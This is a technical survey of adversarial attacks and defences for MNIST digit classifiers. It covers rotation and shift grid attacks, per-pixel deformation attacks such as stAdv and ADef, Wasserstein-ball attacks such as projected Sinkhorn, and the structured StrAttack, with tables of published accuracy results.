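### MNIST accuracy before and after training on transformed digits

The table gives Engstrom and colleagues' results for six training methods. The last three columns use the worst grid point for each image.

| Training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
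|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 98.65% | 88.02% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
| Random changes, up to 30° and 3 pixels | 99.53% | 99.35% | 98.66% | 98.23% | 95.79% |
| Random changes, up to 40° and 4 pixels | 99.34% | 99.31% | 98.65% | 98.49% | 96.95% |
| Worst of 10, up to 30° and 3 pixels | 99.48% | 99.37% | 99.01% | 98.62% | 97.32% |
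| Worst of 10, up to 40° and 4 pixels | 99.42% | 99.39% | 98.89% | 98.85% | 97.88% |

A single random transformation lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while the worst of the 775 lowers it by 73. At most 39% of the test images are misclassified under a shift alone or a rotation alone, so at least 35% are misclassified only when the attacker combines the two.

The failures are also unevenly distributed, with some digits vulnerable to many transformations and others to only a few. If every digit had failed on random transformations at the same rate, ten tries would have left about 55% correctly classified, well below the measured 73%. About a tenth of the digits that the network classified correctly when unaltered failed on at least a fifth of the transformations in the grid.

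Data augmentation, which here means randomly rotating and shifting each training image every time it is used, raises accuracy under the grid attack from 26.02% to 95.79%. Worst-of-k training applies k random transformations to each image, runs the network on all k versions, and trains on the one with the highest loss. With k = 10, this takes roughly six times as long as ordinary training and adds 1.5 points to the accuracy achieved by augmentation over the same range. Neither method reduces accuracy on unaltered digits.

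Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, found a similar benefit. They also trained on the worst of ten random transformations, with a loss that penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the original and transformed images. These networks were between 96.63% and 97.54% accurate under a 300-point grid attack. Their undefended network was only 0.19% accurate, compared with 26.02% in the earlier experiment. Accuracy without a defence therefore varies greatly with the set-up, but networks trained on transformed digits reached about 97% in both papers.

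These training methods protect less well on photographs. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the grid attack reached only 58.90% with augmentation over the attacker's range and 69.17% with worst-of-10 training. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the figures were 32.90% and 52.76%.

Another defence, which requires no change to training, classifies several copies of the incoming image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of its width, and returns the most common answer. On the ordinary MNIST network, this voting lowered accuracy under the grid attack from 26.02% to 18.80%. A digit that the attacker has turned by 30 degrees may reach the network at 45 degrees, far from anything in its training data. Voting improved accuracy for the two networks trained on rotations of up to 40 degrees, raising the better one from 97.88%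 to 98.47%.

### Giving every pixel its own displacement

A deformation field for an MNIST digit has 1,568 adjustable numbers, a horizontal and a vertical displacement for each pixel. That is far too many for a grid search, so the main attacks go back to using gradients.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, call their attack stAdv. Pixel i reads its value from a position (u, v), which is its own position plus its displacement, and the interpolated value is

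x′ᵢ = Σ x_q (1 − |u − u_q|)(1 − |v − v_q|),

where the sum runs over the four pixels q around (u, v). Because the weights vary continuously with the displacement, the program can compute how moving the reading position affects the network's scores. The attack chooses a wrong digit as its target and looks for the field f that minimises

L_adv(f) + τ L_flow(f).

The first term is the highest score among the other digits minus the target's score, or zero once the target is ahead. The second is a smoothness penalty,

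L_flow = Σ √[(Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²],

summed over each pixel p and its neighbours q, where Δu and Δv are the displacements. The weight τ, set to 0.05 in the main experiments, balances the two terms.

The penalty applies only when neighbouring pixels move differently, so shifting the whole image any distance adds no penalty. The attack also sets no limit on how far a pixel can move. Its success rate therefore does not measure robustness over a fixed set of perturbations, and it may change with τ.

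Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, did set a cap. They measured a field by its longest displacement and counted an attack as successful only if that was at most 3 pixels. Their method repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the problem. Let g be a wrong digit's score minus the true digit's score, which is negative while the classifier is right. For each pixel s, the program multiplies the gradient of g at that pixel by the local slope of the image's brightness. This gives a vector c_s that describes how g responds when the pixel's reading position moves. For small displacements t_s,

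g(after) ≈ g(before) + Σ c_s · t_s.

Setting the right-hand side to zero and choosing the displacements with the smallest sum of squares gives

t_s = −g(before) c_s / Σ|c_r|²,

where the sum runs over all pixels r. The slope is zero in blank areas and in the middle of thick strokes, so the displacements concentrate along the edges. The program smooths the field, deforms the image, and repeats the calculation from the new image until the answer changes. In each round it considers all nine wrong digits and picks the one that needs the shortest displacement.

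On two ordinarily trained MNIST networks, ADef needed an average of 7.0 and 4.4 rounds. The longest displacement averaged 1.20 pixels on one network and 1.08 on the other. These small movements changed some pixel values a lot. The average L-infinity size of the change was about 0.75, two and a half times the standard radius.

Xiao and colleagues report a root-mean-square displacement of 0.052 for MNIST after tuning τ to keep the deformation small, but they give no unit. If the unit is a pixel, the displacement is tiny. If they used coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image, as is common in code for such transformations, the displacement is about 0.7 pixels.

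### Deformations against adversarially trained networks

Both papers also attacked networks trained with PGD at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack and network | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| stAdv, model A | 99.95% | 48.38% |
| stAdv, model B | 99.98% | 49.82% |
| stAdv, model C | 100.00% | 28.13% |
| ADef, network A | 99.85% | 6.67% |
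| ADef, network B | 99.51% | 20.35% |

Model C in the stAdv experiments and network B in the ADef experiments have the same layer sizes, and the two attacks had fairly similar success rates against them after PGD training. The larger differences in the table may therefore be due as much to the networks as to the attacks.

PGD training makes these attacks fail more often, which seems to contradict the L-infinity-trained network's 1.20% accuracy under grid search. Part of the explanation may be that the deformation attacks miss weaknesses. Shifting a whole digit by up to 3 pixels is within ADef's limit, yet shifts alone reduced the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' L-infinity-trained network to 34.13%. The comparison is not exact, because the networks differ and the grid includes diagonal shifts of up to 4.2 pixels, but gradient search had already missed most failures in a problem with only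 three parameters.

ADef's formula suggests how it could miss deformations that would work. If the scores barely respond to small changes, as one would expect after PGD training, the vectors c_s are short and the formula gives long displacements. A displacement field that exceeds 3 pixels counts as a failed attack, even if a shorter one would have worked. The 6.67% is therefore a lower limit on the share of digits that the classifier can be made to misclassify with deformations of up to 3 pixels.

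Training on ADef's own deformations defended against ADef less well than PGD training did. ADef still succeeded on 54.16% of digits with network A and 45.07% with network B. Alaifari and colleagues call the result remarkable and want similar tests on ImageNet before drawing firm conclusions. One possible reason is that ADef stops soon after the network's answer changes, so the network trains on the mildest deformations that fool it, while PGD keeps raising the loss.

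Deformation attacks may also test a different weakness from rotations. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that attacks like stAdv tend to rearrange pixels within small regions instead of changing the overall shape, whatever the weight on smoothness. On ImageNet photographs, ADef's success rate fell from 99.12% with no smoothing of its deformation fields to 67.54% with the widest filter.

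### Allowed size, borders and blur

A limit in degrees is hard to compare with a limit in pixels. Ink 10 pixels from the centre moves about 5.2 pixels when the digit is rotated by 30 degrees, and about 1.7 pixels when it is rotated by 10. The rotations in the grid experiment therefore move some ink much further than ADef's limit allows, although they keep the digit's shape.

Small transformations usually do little harm on average. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, a 2026 paper on a developmental learning system, tested a model trained only on centred MNIST digits. Shifts of 1 or 2 pixels, rotations of 5 degrees and a 20% change of scale each lowered its 87.4% accuracy only slightly, and accuracy fell gradually as the changes grew larger. Vertical shifts did more harm than horizontal ones. These results are averages for a given transformation,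 whereas an attacker can choose a different one for each digit.

The border matters if a transformation pushes ink out of the image. MNIST digits fit in a 20 by 20 box near the centre, so a 3-pixel shift rarely cuts any off. *TASTE* (2026) avoided this problem by placing each digit on a blank 64 by 64 canvas before training a convolutional network. Shifting the digits then did not change accuracy, but rotating them still lowered it. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) instead let ink that left one side re-enter on the other. It also excluded the 9s so that rotated 6s would not be confused with them.

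Engstrom and colleagues tested the effect of borders only on photographs. Extra padding that kept the whole picture in view did not protect their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy under the grid attack was 6.55% with the padding and 2.80% without it. However, accuracy did depend on how the empty border was filled. A network trained on transformed images with black borders scored 59.87% when the attack also used black borders, but 40.55% when the attack filled them with a mirror image of the picture.

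Interpolation blurs the digit. Shifting a one-pixel-wide vertical line sideways by half a pixel turns it into two columns at half brightness, so the attack changes the stroke's sharpness as well as its position. Five equally spaced shifts from −3 to 3 pixels include −1.5 and 1.5, so 16 of the 25 shift combinations blur the digit even without a rotation. A test restricted to whole-pixel shifts would separate the two effects.

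Blur alone probably doesn't explain why L-infinity training did so much harm. Rotation also blurs strokes, yet under rotations alone the L-infinity-trained network did about as well as the ordinary one (72.03% against 70.98%). It did much worse under shifts, scoring 34.13% against the ordinary network's 89.80%.

Blurring the image is also an unreliable defence. Xiao and colleagues averaged each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 by 3 square, which restored the correct answer for 59% to 80% of their altered MNIST digits. When they included the averaging step in the network under attack, their stAdv attack again succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

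### Building rotation into the network

Augmentation adds rotated digits to the training data so that a network learns to handle rotation, and it can affect robustness more than the type of classifier does. Fawzi and Frossard found that a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, could become more resistant to geometric changes than convolutional networks if it was trained on transformed digits and they were not.

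Another approach is to build the symmetry into the network. In a rotation-equivariant network, turning the input turns the internal feature maps in a corresponding way. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) compared an ordinary convolutional network with two such designs, each with about 34,000 parameters. G-CNNs build in quarter turns and mirror images, while H-Nets build in rotations of any angle.

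| Attack on MNIST | Ordinary network | G-CNN | H-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, up to 10° | 1.2% | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| Shift, up to 3 pixels | 2.6% | 1.4% | 17.6% |
| Both | 6.2% | 3.4% | 20.5% |
| stAdv | 92.6% | 80.1% | 77.7% |

The figures are the average share of attacks that succeeded, so the percentage of digits with at least one damaging transformation could be much higher. The H-Net did worse than the ordinary network even under rotation, the change it was designed for. The G-CNN did better, although its built-in symmetry doesn't cover any of the small angles tested. Both resisted stAdv somewhat more often than the ordinary network, but stAdv still fooled them more than three-quarters of the time. Two standard pixel attacks fooled the classifiers almost every time, so the built-in symmetry gave no significant protection against per-pixel changes.

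*Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) tests a model that tries several orientations of a digit and keeps the one that gives the most confident answer. This greatly improved accuracy on MNIST digits at extreme angles but lowered it on upright ones, because a wrong orientation sometimes produced higher confidence than the right one. The paper suggests keeping the digit upright unless another orientation raises confidence by a large enough margin.

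*Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) tested a quantum classifier with built-in rotational symmetry on upright and rotated MNIST digits, using L-infinity attacks. Removing information about the average brightness of each ring around the centre made the classifier more robust. This preserved accuracy on unaltered images better than adversarial training did, and also helped against attacks computed on several other models.

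## Experiments that move ink at a limited transport cost

Rotations and shifts move all the ink in a digit together. A limit on transport cost is looser, because the attacker may move ink from any pixel to any other as long as the total of ink times distance stays small. There are too many allowed images for a grid search, so the experiments rely on gradient attacks, whose strength is hard to judge. One defended MNIST network was 95% accurate against the first attack of this kind but 1% accurate against a later attack under the same limit.

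### Transport plans and the Wasserstein ball

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed this perturbation set for image classifiers. They first divide each image by its total ink, so that its pixels sum to 1. A transport plan Π is a table in which Πᵢⱼ is the amount of ink that goes from pixel i to pixel j. A cost matrix C gives the cost Cᵢⱼ of moving one unit of ink between those pixels. The Wasserstein distance between images x and z is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns x into z:

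d(x, z) = min Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ, Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ and Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The first condition accounts for all the ink in the original image, and the second ensures that the arriving ink forms the new image. Suppose three pixels in a row hold 0.6, 0.4 and 0 of the ink, and the attacker wants 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One plan with the lowest transport cost moves 0.2 two pixels, from the first to the third, and leaves the rest in place, for a cost of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

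The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every image within Wasserstein distance ε of the original. Wong and colleagues set the transport cost per unit of ink to the straight-line distance between pixels, which is 1 for a horizontal or vertical neighbour and 1.41 for a diagonal one. With a radius of 0.5, an attacker can move half the ink by one pixel or a quarter of it by two.

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, measured how far rotations and shifts move MNIST digits on this scale. A 5-degree rotation gave an average distance of 0.5, and a 20-degree rotation gave 1.5. When they increased a shift from 5% to 20% of the image's width, the Wasserstein distance rose from 1.0 to 4.2, while the L2 distance only doubled, from 5.2 to 10.3.

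Some papers on "Wasserstein" robustness limit the distance between whole collections of images, not the movement of ink between pixels. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, let an attacker change some images more than others within an overall limit. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) also lets the attacker divide the weight of one test image among several altered versions.

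### The projected Sinkhorn attack

Wong and colleagues attack with PGD, using a Wasserstein ball instead of a per-pixel ball. Each round starts with the usual step along the sign of the gradient. The result, w, usually lies outside the ball, so the program searches for the image z in the ball closest to w in L2 distance.

In an L-infinity ball, this return step only has to cut each pixel's change back to the limit. In a Wasserstein ball, the program must find a transport plan along with the image, and a full plan for MNIST has 784 × 784 = 614,656 entries. An exact solution in every round would take too long with a general-purpose solver. Wong and colleagues therefore solve an approximate problem, which is to minimise

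½‖w − z‖² + (1/λ) Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

over all plans that cost at most ε. The second term is an entropy penalty, which favours plans that spread ink over many destinations. It also gives the best plan a simple form,

Πᵢⱼ = aᵢ · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) · bⱼ,

with one number aᵢ for each starting pixel, one number bⱼ for each destination, and a single price ψ on distance. The program finds these numbers by repeating three updates:

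1. It rescales the rows of the plan, through a, until they match the ink in the original image.
2. It rescales the columns, through b, until they match the returned image, whose pixels are zⱼ = wⱼ − (log bⱼ)/λ.
3. It raises the price ψ if the plan costs more than ε, or lowers it if the plan costs less.

The Sinkhorn iteration, an older method for approximating Wasserstein distances, also alternates between rows and columns. The attack adds an update to the multiplier on transport cost and changes the column update, hence the name projected Sinkhorn.

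To save more computation, Wong and colleagues allow ink to move only within a 5 by 5 square around its starting pixel. Each pixel then has at most 25 destinations, which reduces the plan to at most 19,600 entries. Hu and colleagues point out that such a plan cannot shift a digit by more than 2 pixels.

The penalty makes the return step inexact, although the plans it produces still stay within the transport cost limit. If λ is small, the penalty dominates and the returned image is badly blurred. Wong and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 1,000 and found no adversarial examples at 1 or 10, and almost none at 100. They used 1,000 for their main MNIST experiments.

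### First results on MNIST

The test began at a radius of 0.3 and increased it by 10% every 10 steps, stopping when the predicted digit changed or after 200 steps. A network with standard training, 98.90% accurate on unaltered digits, misclassified 50% of images at radius 0.5 and 94% at radius 1.

Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification, which removes almost all L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, helped only marginally. This may be because rounding can enlarge an attacker's change. If an attacker moves slightly more than half the ink from a full pixel to a blank neighbour, rounding empties the first pixel and fills the second, which has the same effect as moving all the ink but at about half the transport cost.

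Wong and colleagues also trained a network against their attack. For each training image, they gradually raised the radius from 0.1 towards 2.1 and stopped at the first adversarial example, to avoid producing a network that is robust up to one chosen radius and fails just beyond it. The trained network was 96.95% accurate on unaltered digits. It resisted the attack better than any other network they tested and was the only one whose accuracy the attack could not reduce to zero.

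### Free brightness and clamped pixels

Hu and colleagues found two flaws in this set-up. The first is that dividing each image by its total ink removes information about its overall brightness, so an image and a dimmer copy of it are at Wasserstein distance zero. When they divided the pixel values of the MNIST test images by 30, the defended network misclassified 86% of the images.

This shows a gap in the definition more than a practical danger, since ink dimmed from full brightness to one-thirtieth of it is hard for a person to see on a black background. The original attack did not use this gap, because it scaled its images back to their original total ink.

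The other flaw comes from clamping, or setting any pixel above 1 back to 1. A transport plan can move ink from several pixels onto one that is already full. Clamping removes the excess, which changes the total amount of ink. After rescaling, every remaining pixel holds a larger share of the ink, so the clamped image may lie outside the ball. The original attack rarely broke the limit this way because it often used less than half its budget. When Hu and colleagues combined clamping with stronger attacks, the images exceeded the limit by 50% on average, and sometimes by more than 200%.

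Their repaired ball contains the images x′ that meet three conditions:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε, Σ x′ᵢ = Σ xᵢ, and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel,

where d still compares the images after each has been divided by its total. Dimming now breaks the second condition, and overfilled pixels break the third. Hu and colleagues added the upper limit on pixels to the Sinkhorn updates, so that the program returns directly to the repaired ball and has no need to clamp.

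The extra condition barely affected the attack's strength. On an ordinary network, the average radius needed to change the answer rose from 0.443 to 0.460. Running time on the test set increased from 34 to 78 minutes, but starting each return step from the previous round's solution cut it to 38 minutes.

### A better step and an exact return

A larger weakness of the original attack was that its gradient step used only the sign of the gradient, so it changed pixels by the same amount whether they affected the loss strongly or hardly at all. Hu and colleagues made the change proportional to the gradient and took larger steps. The average radius the attack needed to succeed on the ordinary network fell to 0.135.

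They then attacked the network that Wong and colleagues had defended. The table shows its accuracy at three radii, which Hu and colleagues give as multiples of 1/784.

| Attack on the defended network | 100/784 (0.13) | 200/784 (0.26) | 500/784 (0.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 91% | 83% |
| Larger steps | 88% | 69% | 12% |
| Larger steps, proportional to the gradient | 39% | 8% | 1% |

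At the two smaller radii, most of the drop in accuracy came from using the gradient's size as well as its sign. For radii up to 50/784, Hu and colleagues list the accuracy under the original attack as 100%, which is higher than the network's accuracy on unaltered digits. They may therefore have counted only digits the network classified correctly before the attack, but that would not explain drops this large.

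In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) tested how accurately projected Sinkhorn returns an image to the allowed ball. They took two random 400-pixel images 0.797 apart and used the method to bring one into a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. The nearest image in the ball lies on its boundary, at a distance of 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn produced images at distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the strength of the penalty. With a radius of 1.0, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but projected Sinkhorn still moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555.

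In each round, this return step undoes some of the attack's progress by pulling the image back towards the original. With small gradient steps, the attack made almost no progress. Weakening the penalty made the attack stronger, but below a certain level the calculation failed numerically.

Wu and colleagues avoid the approximation by searching over transport plans directly. The gradient step changes the entries of the plan, and the program then finds the nearest plan that moves the right amount of ink from each pixel and stays within the cost limit. For a fixed penalty on distance, this separates into one easy problem for each starting pixel. The program finds the penalty in about 15 trials of bisection, raising it when the resulting plan exceeds the cost limit and lowering it otherwise.

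They also built an attack based on the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no return step. In each round, the attack finds the allowed plan that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards it. It uses a small entropy penalty too, but it was nearly as strong as the exact attack and took less time per iteration. After either attack, a separate calculation brings all pixels back to between 0 and 1 while keeping the total ink unchanged and staying within the cost limit.

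*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) later simplified the search by describing a change as ink flowing between horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels. An MNIST image has 1,512 such flows. If diagonal moves cost 2 instead of 1.41, the Wasserstein distance between two images equals the smallest sum of absolute flows that turns one into the other. A limit on transport cost then becomes an L1 limit on the flows. Wegel and colleagues present a PGD attack that searches over these flows, which they say takes much less computation than earlier attacks.

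### How far the first accuracy figures were off

Wu and colleagues ran the original attack and their exact attack on three MNIST networks. They had trained the third network themselves, against their Frank-Wolfe attack at radius 0.3.

| Network | Attack | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Projected Sinkhorn | 96.5% | 78.0% | 40.1% |
| Ordinary training | Exact | 63.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
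| Trained against projected Sinkhorn | Projected Sinkhorn | 95.0% | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| Trained against projected Sinkhorn | Exact | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Trained against Frank-Wolfe | Projected Sinkhorn | 94.9% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Trained against Frank-Wolfe | Exact | 92.6% | 80.2% | 59.7% |

At radius 0.3, the original attack made the defended network look 12.5 points better than the ordinary one, but under the exact attack it was slightly worse. At 0.1, the defended network was 1.5 points worse under the original attack and 62 points worse under the exact one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the defended network's training had overfitted the weak original attack. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same thing on MNIST, where a network they trained against a one-step attack had no resistance to PGD.

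Testing with the improved attack of Hu and colleagues had also overstated this network's robustness. The network kept 39% accuracy under that attack at a radius of 0.13, but only 1.1% under the exact attack at the smaller radius of 0.1.

For comparison, later attacks lowered the accuracy of the L-infinity network of Mądry and colleagues by less than 5 points from its level under the original PGD. Both networks were adversarially trained with a form of PGD, so knowing the method helps little in judging how far to trust the result. In the L-infinity ball, PGD returns exactly to the nearest allowed image, and many random restarts had reached similar losses. The first Wasserstein attack had passed no comparable test when its accuracy figures were published.

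Two simple checks would have exposed the problem. One is to measure how much of the allowed distance an attack uses. At radius 0.5, projected Sinkhorn moved the first 100 test digits by only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.44 for the exact attack. The other check is to increase the radius. A larger ball contains every image in a smaller one, so true robustness cannot improve as the radius grows. But under projected Sinkhorn with a weaker penalty, the defended network's accuracy rose from 82.7% at radius 0.3 to 90.5% at 0.5.

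The newer methods can also fail the second check. Against the same network, accuracy under the Frank-Wolfe attack rose from 4.8% at radius 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. Without the final correction of pixel values, accuracy fell steadily to zero, so the correction was undoing the attack. The exact attack did not have this problem there, but the 59.7% accuracy it gave for the newly trained network is still only an upper bound on true robustness.

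### Training against the stronger attacks

Training against a better attack helps. The Frank-Wolfe network kept 59.7% accuracy at radius 0.5, where the exact attack reduced the other two networks' accuracy to almost zero. It was 95.83% accurate on unaltered digits, about 3 points below the ordinary network. Training at radius 0.4 or 0.5 failed altogether.

Hu and colleagues trained their own network while raising the radius from 0.1 to 10. Under their improved attack, the network was 81% accurate at a radius of 0.13 and 41% accurate at 0.51. On unaltered digits it was 92.8% accurate, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary network. In the rotation and shift experiments, by contrast, training on transformed digits had not reduced accuracy on unaltered ones.

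The training also gave little protection against ordinary movements of ink. After a rotation of 20 degrees, the robust network of Hu and colleagues was 79.1% accurate and the ordinary one 91.9%. After a shift of 20% of the image's width, their accuracies were similar, at 49.3% and 48.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network was not robust at a large enough radius, which is plausible for this shift because its average distance is 4.2. But the robust network also did worse after a rotation of 5 degrees (91.0% against 98.5%), which has an average distance of only 0.5.

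### The worst plans move only a few pixels

The Wasserstein ball includes small shifts and bends, but other changes within it are far more damaging. Hu and colleagues' ordinary network was 98.5% accurate on digits rotated by 5 degrees. Wu and colleagues' exact attack reduced a similar network to 0.0% accuracy at radius 0.5, about the same transport cost as the rotation. Some of the difference arises because the rotation was fixed in advance, while the attack computed a separate plan for each digit. Still, accuracy over the whole ball can greatly understate how well a network handles strokes that move as a unit.

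Wong and colleagues noticed that their attack's changes followed the shapes in the image, and took this as a sign that Wasserstein attacks adapt to image content. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the entropy penalty. A strong penalty makes every pixel spread its ink evenly among its neighbours. Inside a uniform area, each pixel receives as much ink as it loses, but the edge of a stroke loses more ink than it receives, so the change outlines the stroke. The outlines appeared when Wu and colleagues increased the penalty in their own attack. With a small penalty or none, the attacks changed only a few pixels.

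This agrees with the linear case, where the best move under a transport budget is the one with the largest drop in weight per pixel of distance. Long moves use more of the budget, but neighbouring pixels can still move in different directions.

Hu and colleagues propose adding a smoothness condition, such as a limit on how much the displacements vary across the image. Such a limit would make the allowed set non-convex, which their projection method could not easily handle. *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) raises the different objection that transport between whole images can misjudge similarity when patches inside an image change places. It proposes comparing the images' collections of small patches instead.

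### Networks trained for L-infinity robustness

Wong and colleagues also attacked a network trained to be provably robust to L-infinity changes of up to 0.1. This network had not been trained on moved ink, but the attack needed a substantially larger radius to fool it as often as the ordinary or rounding-based network. When they restricted ink movement to 3 by 3 squares, the provably robust network was 41% accurate at a radius of 1.83, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary one. With 5 by 5 squares, the attack eventually reduced both networks' accuracy to zero.

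The same happened on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.1, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 3%, while that of a network certified for L-infinity changes of up to 2/255 fell only from 66% to 61%. These results suggest that per-pixel robustness can help against other kinds of change.

The L-infinity proof guarantees almost none of this resistance, because a transport plan with a low cost can empty or fill any single pixel. For the same reason, interval bounds cannot extend the proof to the radii in these tests. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) gave the first certified defence against changes limited by transport cost, by adding random noise to the flows between neighbouring pixels.

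The evidence for this resistance comes from projected Sinkhorn, the attack that later proved weak. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report testing the certified digit network with their stronger attacks. The network's true accuracy must therefore be lower than the original curves show at many radii. However, it had not been trained against projected Sinkhorn, so it could not have overfitted to that attack as the defended network did.

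A different kind of attack gave a similar result. Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, altered the internal values of a digit-generating network until the digit it produced fooled a classifier, while keeping the Wasserstein distance from the original digit small. Across 90 generated digits, the average distance was 0.08 for an ordinary classifier and 0.19 for the L-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer, the averages were 0.12 and 0.32. These distances may not be on the same scale as the radii above. The two classifiers also had different designs, so the training may explain only part of the gap.

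L-infinity training may help here because it keeps the total size of the weights small, which limits the differences between neighbouring weights that a short move of ink exploits. In the grid experiments, however, an L-infinity-trained network did far worse than an ordinary one on digits shifted by up to 3 pixels. A 3-pixel shift has a Wasserstein distance of 3, which is larger than any radius Wong and colleagues tested, and a 5 by 5 plan cannot produce it. L-infinity training can therefore make a network more resistant to short, scattered movements of ink but less resistant to a shift of the whole digit.

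## Experiments with blocks, lines and smooth patterns

An attacker can add a pattern to the digit instead of moving the ink already there. The pattern's shape can be restricted, for example to a few small blocks, to rows and columns that change together, or to gradual changes in brightness. On MNIST, attacks restricted to a few blocks can succeed almost as often as attacks without that restriction. It is harder to say whether attacks with restricted shapes are stronger than per-pixel attacks, because the answer depends on how the size of a change is measured.

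### A penalty on scattered changes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, designed an attack called StrAttack that favours changes concentrated in a few blocks. A window of r by r pixels slides over the image in steps of S pixels, and each position of the window defines one block. On MNIST, a 2 by 2 window gives 196 separate blocks if S = 2 and 729 overlapping ones if S = 1. If δ_B is the part of the change δ that lies in block B, the group norm is

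g(δ) = Σ ‖δ_B‖₂, summed over all blocks B.

Suppose an attacker changes four pixels by 0.5 each. If the four pixels make up one of the separate blocks, the change in that block has an L2 size of 1, so g = 1. If they lie in four different blocks, each block contributes 0.5 and g = 2. All four per-pixel norms are the same in both cases.

The attack chooses a wrong digit as its target and minimises

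f(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ g(δ),

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1 and every change below a limit ε. The term f is positive as long as some other digit outscores the target, and zero once the target leads. Without the group norm and the limit ε, this is the C&W attack of Carlini and Wagner, a standard method for finding small L2 changes.

Ordinary gradient steps handle g badly, because it has a kink wherever a whole block is unchanged, and those are the solutions the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues therefore use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which gives each part of the problem its own copy of the change and gradually forces the copies to agree. One round has five steps:

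1. One copy shrinks the whole change by a fixed factor, which reduces its L2 size.
2. Another copy cuts each pixel back to its allowed range.
3. A further copy handles the blocks. It sets a block to zero if its L2 size is at most τ/ρ, and otherwise reduces the size by τ/ρ.
4. A shared copy takes a gradient step that lowers f and moves towards the other copies.
5. The program updates the multipliers, which record how far each copy still differs from the shared one.

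The parameter ρ sets how strongly the method pushes the copies to agree. If τ/ρ is 0.2, a block of size 0.15 becomes zero and one of size 0.5 shrinks to 0.3. Every step has an exact formula, so the program needs no inner search. Overlapping blocks use more memory because each one needs its own copy of the whole image.

Xu and colleagues also describe a refinement that holds the change in nearly unchanged pixels at zero and optimises the rest again without the group penalty. Their formula drops every pixel whose change is below a threshold. Read literally, this would discard all darkening, because darkening is a negative change, but they presumably mean the absolute change.

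### Fewer pixels at a similar L2 size

For MNIST, Xu and colleagues took 1,000 test digits and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong digits, which makes 9,000 attacks per method. The table gives what they call the average case.

| Attack | Success | Pixels changed | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 35.8% | 466 | 39.4 | 3.17 | 0.72 |
| Repeated gradient steps | 100% | 588 | 30.9 | 2.41 | 0.57 |
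| C&W | 100% | 493 | 21.3 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| StrAttack, separate blocks | 100% | 119 | 18.1 | 2.16 | 0.47 |
| StrAttack, overlapping blocks | 100% | 157 | 16.2 | 1.95 | 0.51 |

With separate blocks, StrAttack changed about a quarter as many pixels as C&W, but the L2 size of its changes was 14% larger. With overlapping blocks, it changed about a third as many pixels as C&W, and the L2 sizes were almost equal. In one example, which turned a 4 into a 3, the largest changes were where the strokes of a 3 would go.

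Xu and colleagues also kept only the largest changes in each C&W example, so that it altered the same number of pixels as StrAttack did. Only 6.7% of these examples still fooled the network, a figure they do not break down by data set. C&W examples evidently depend on their small changes, even though a different arrangement of changes can fool the network without them. But the test puts C&W at a disadvantage, because the remaining pixels were not readjusted after the small changes were removed. None of the rival attacks in the table is designed to keep the number of altered pixels low, either, so a version of C&W that minimises the L0 norm would have been a closer match.

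A second experiment tested the attacks under the same L-infinity limit on an MNIST network trained with the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues. At a limit of 0.3, StrAttack and an L-infinity version of C&W each fooled the network on 10% of digits, and repeated gradient steps did so on 9%. At 0.4, the figures were 99%, 96% and 94%. StrAttack changed 279 pixels on average, compared with 723 and 654 for the other two.

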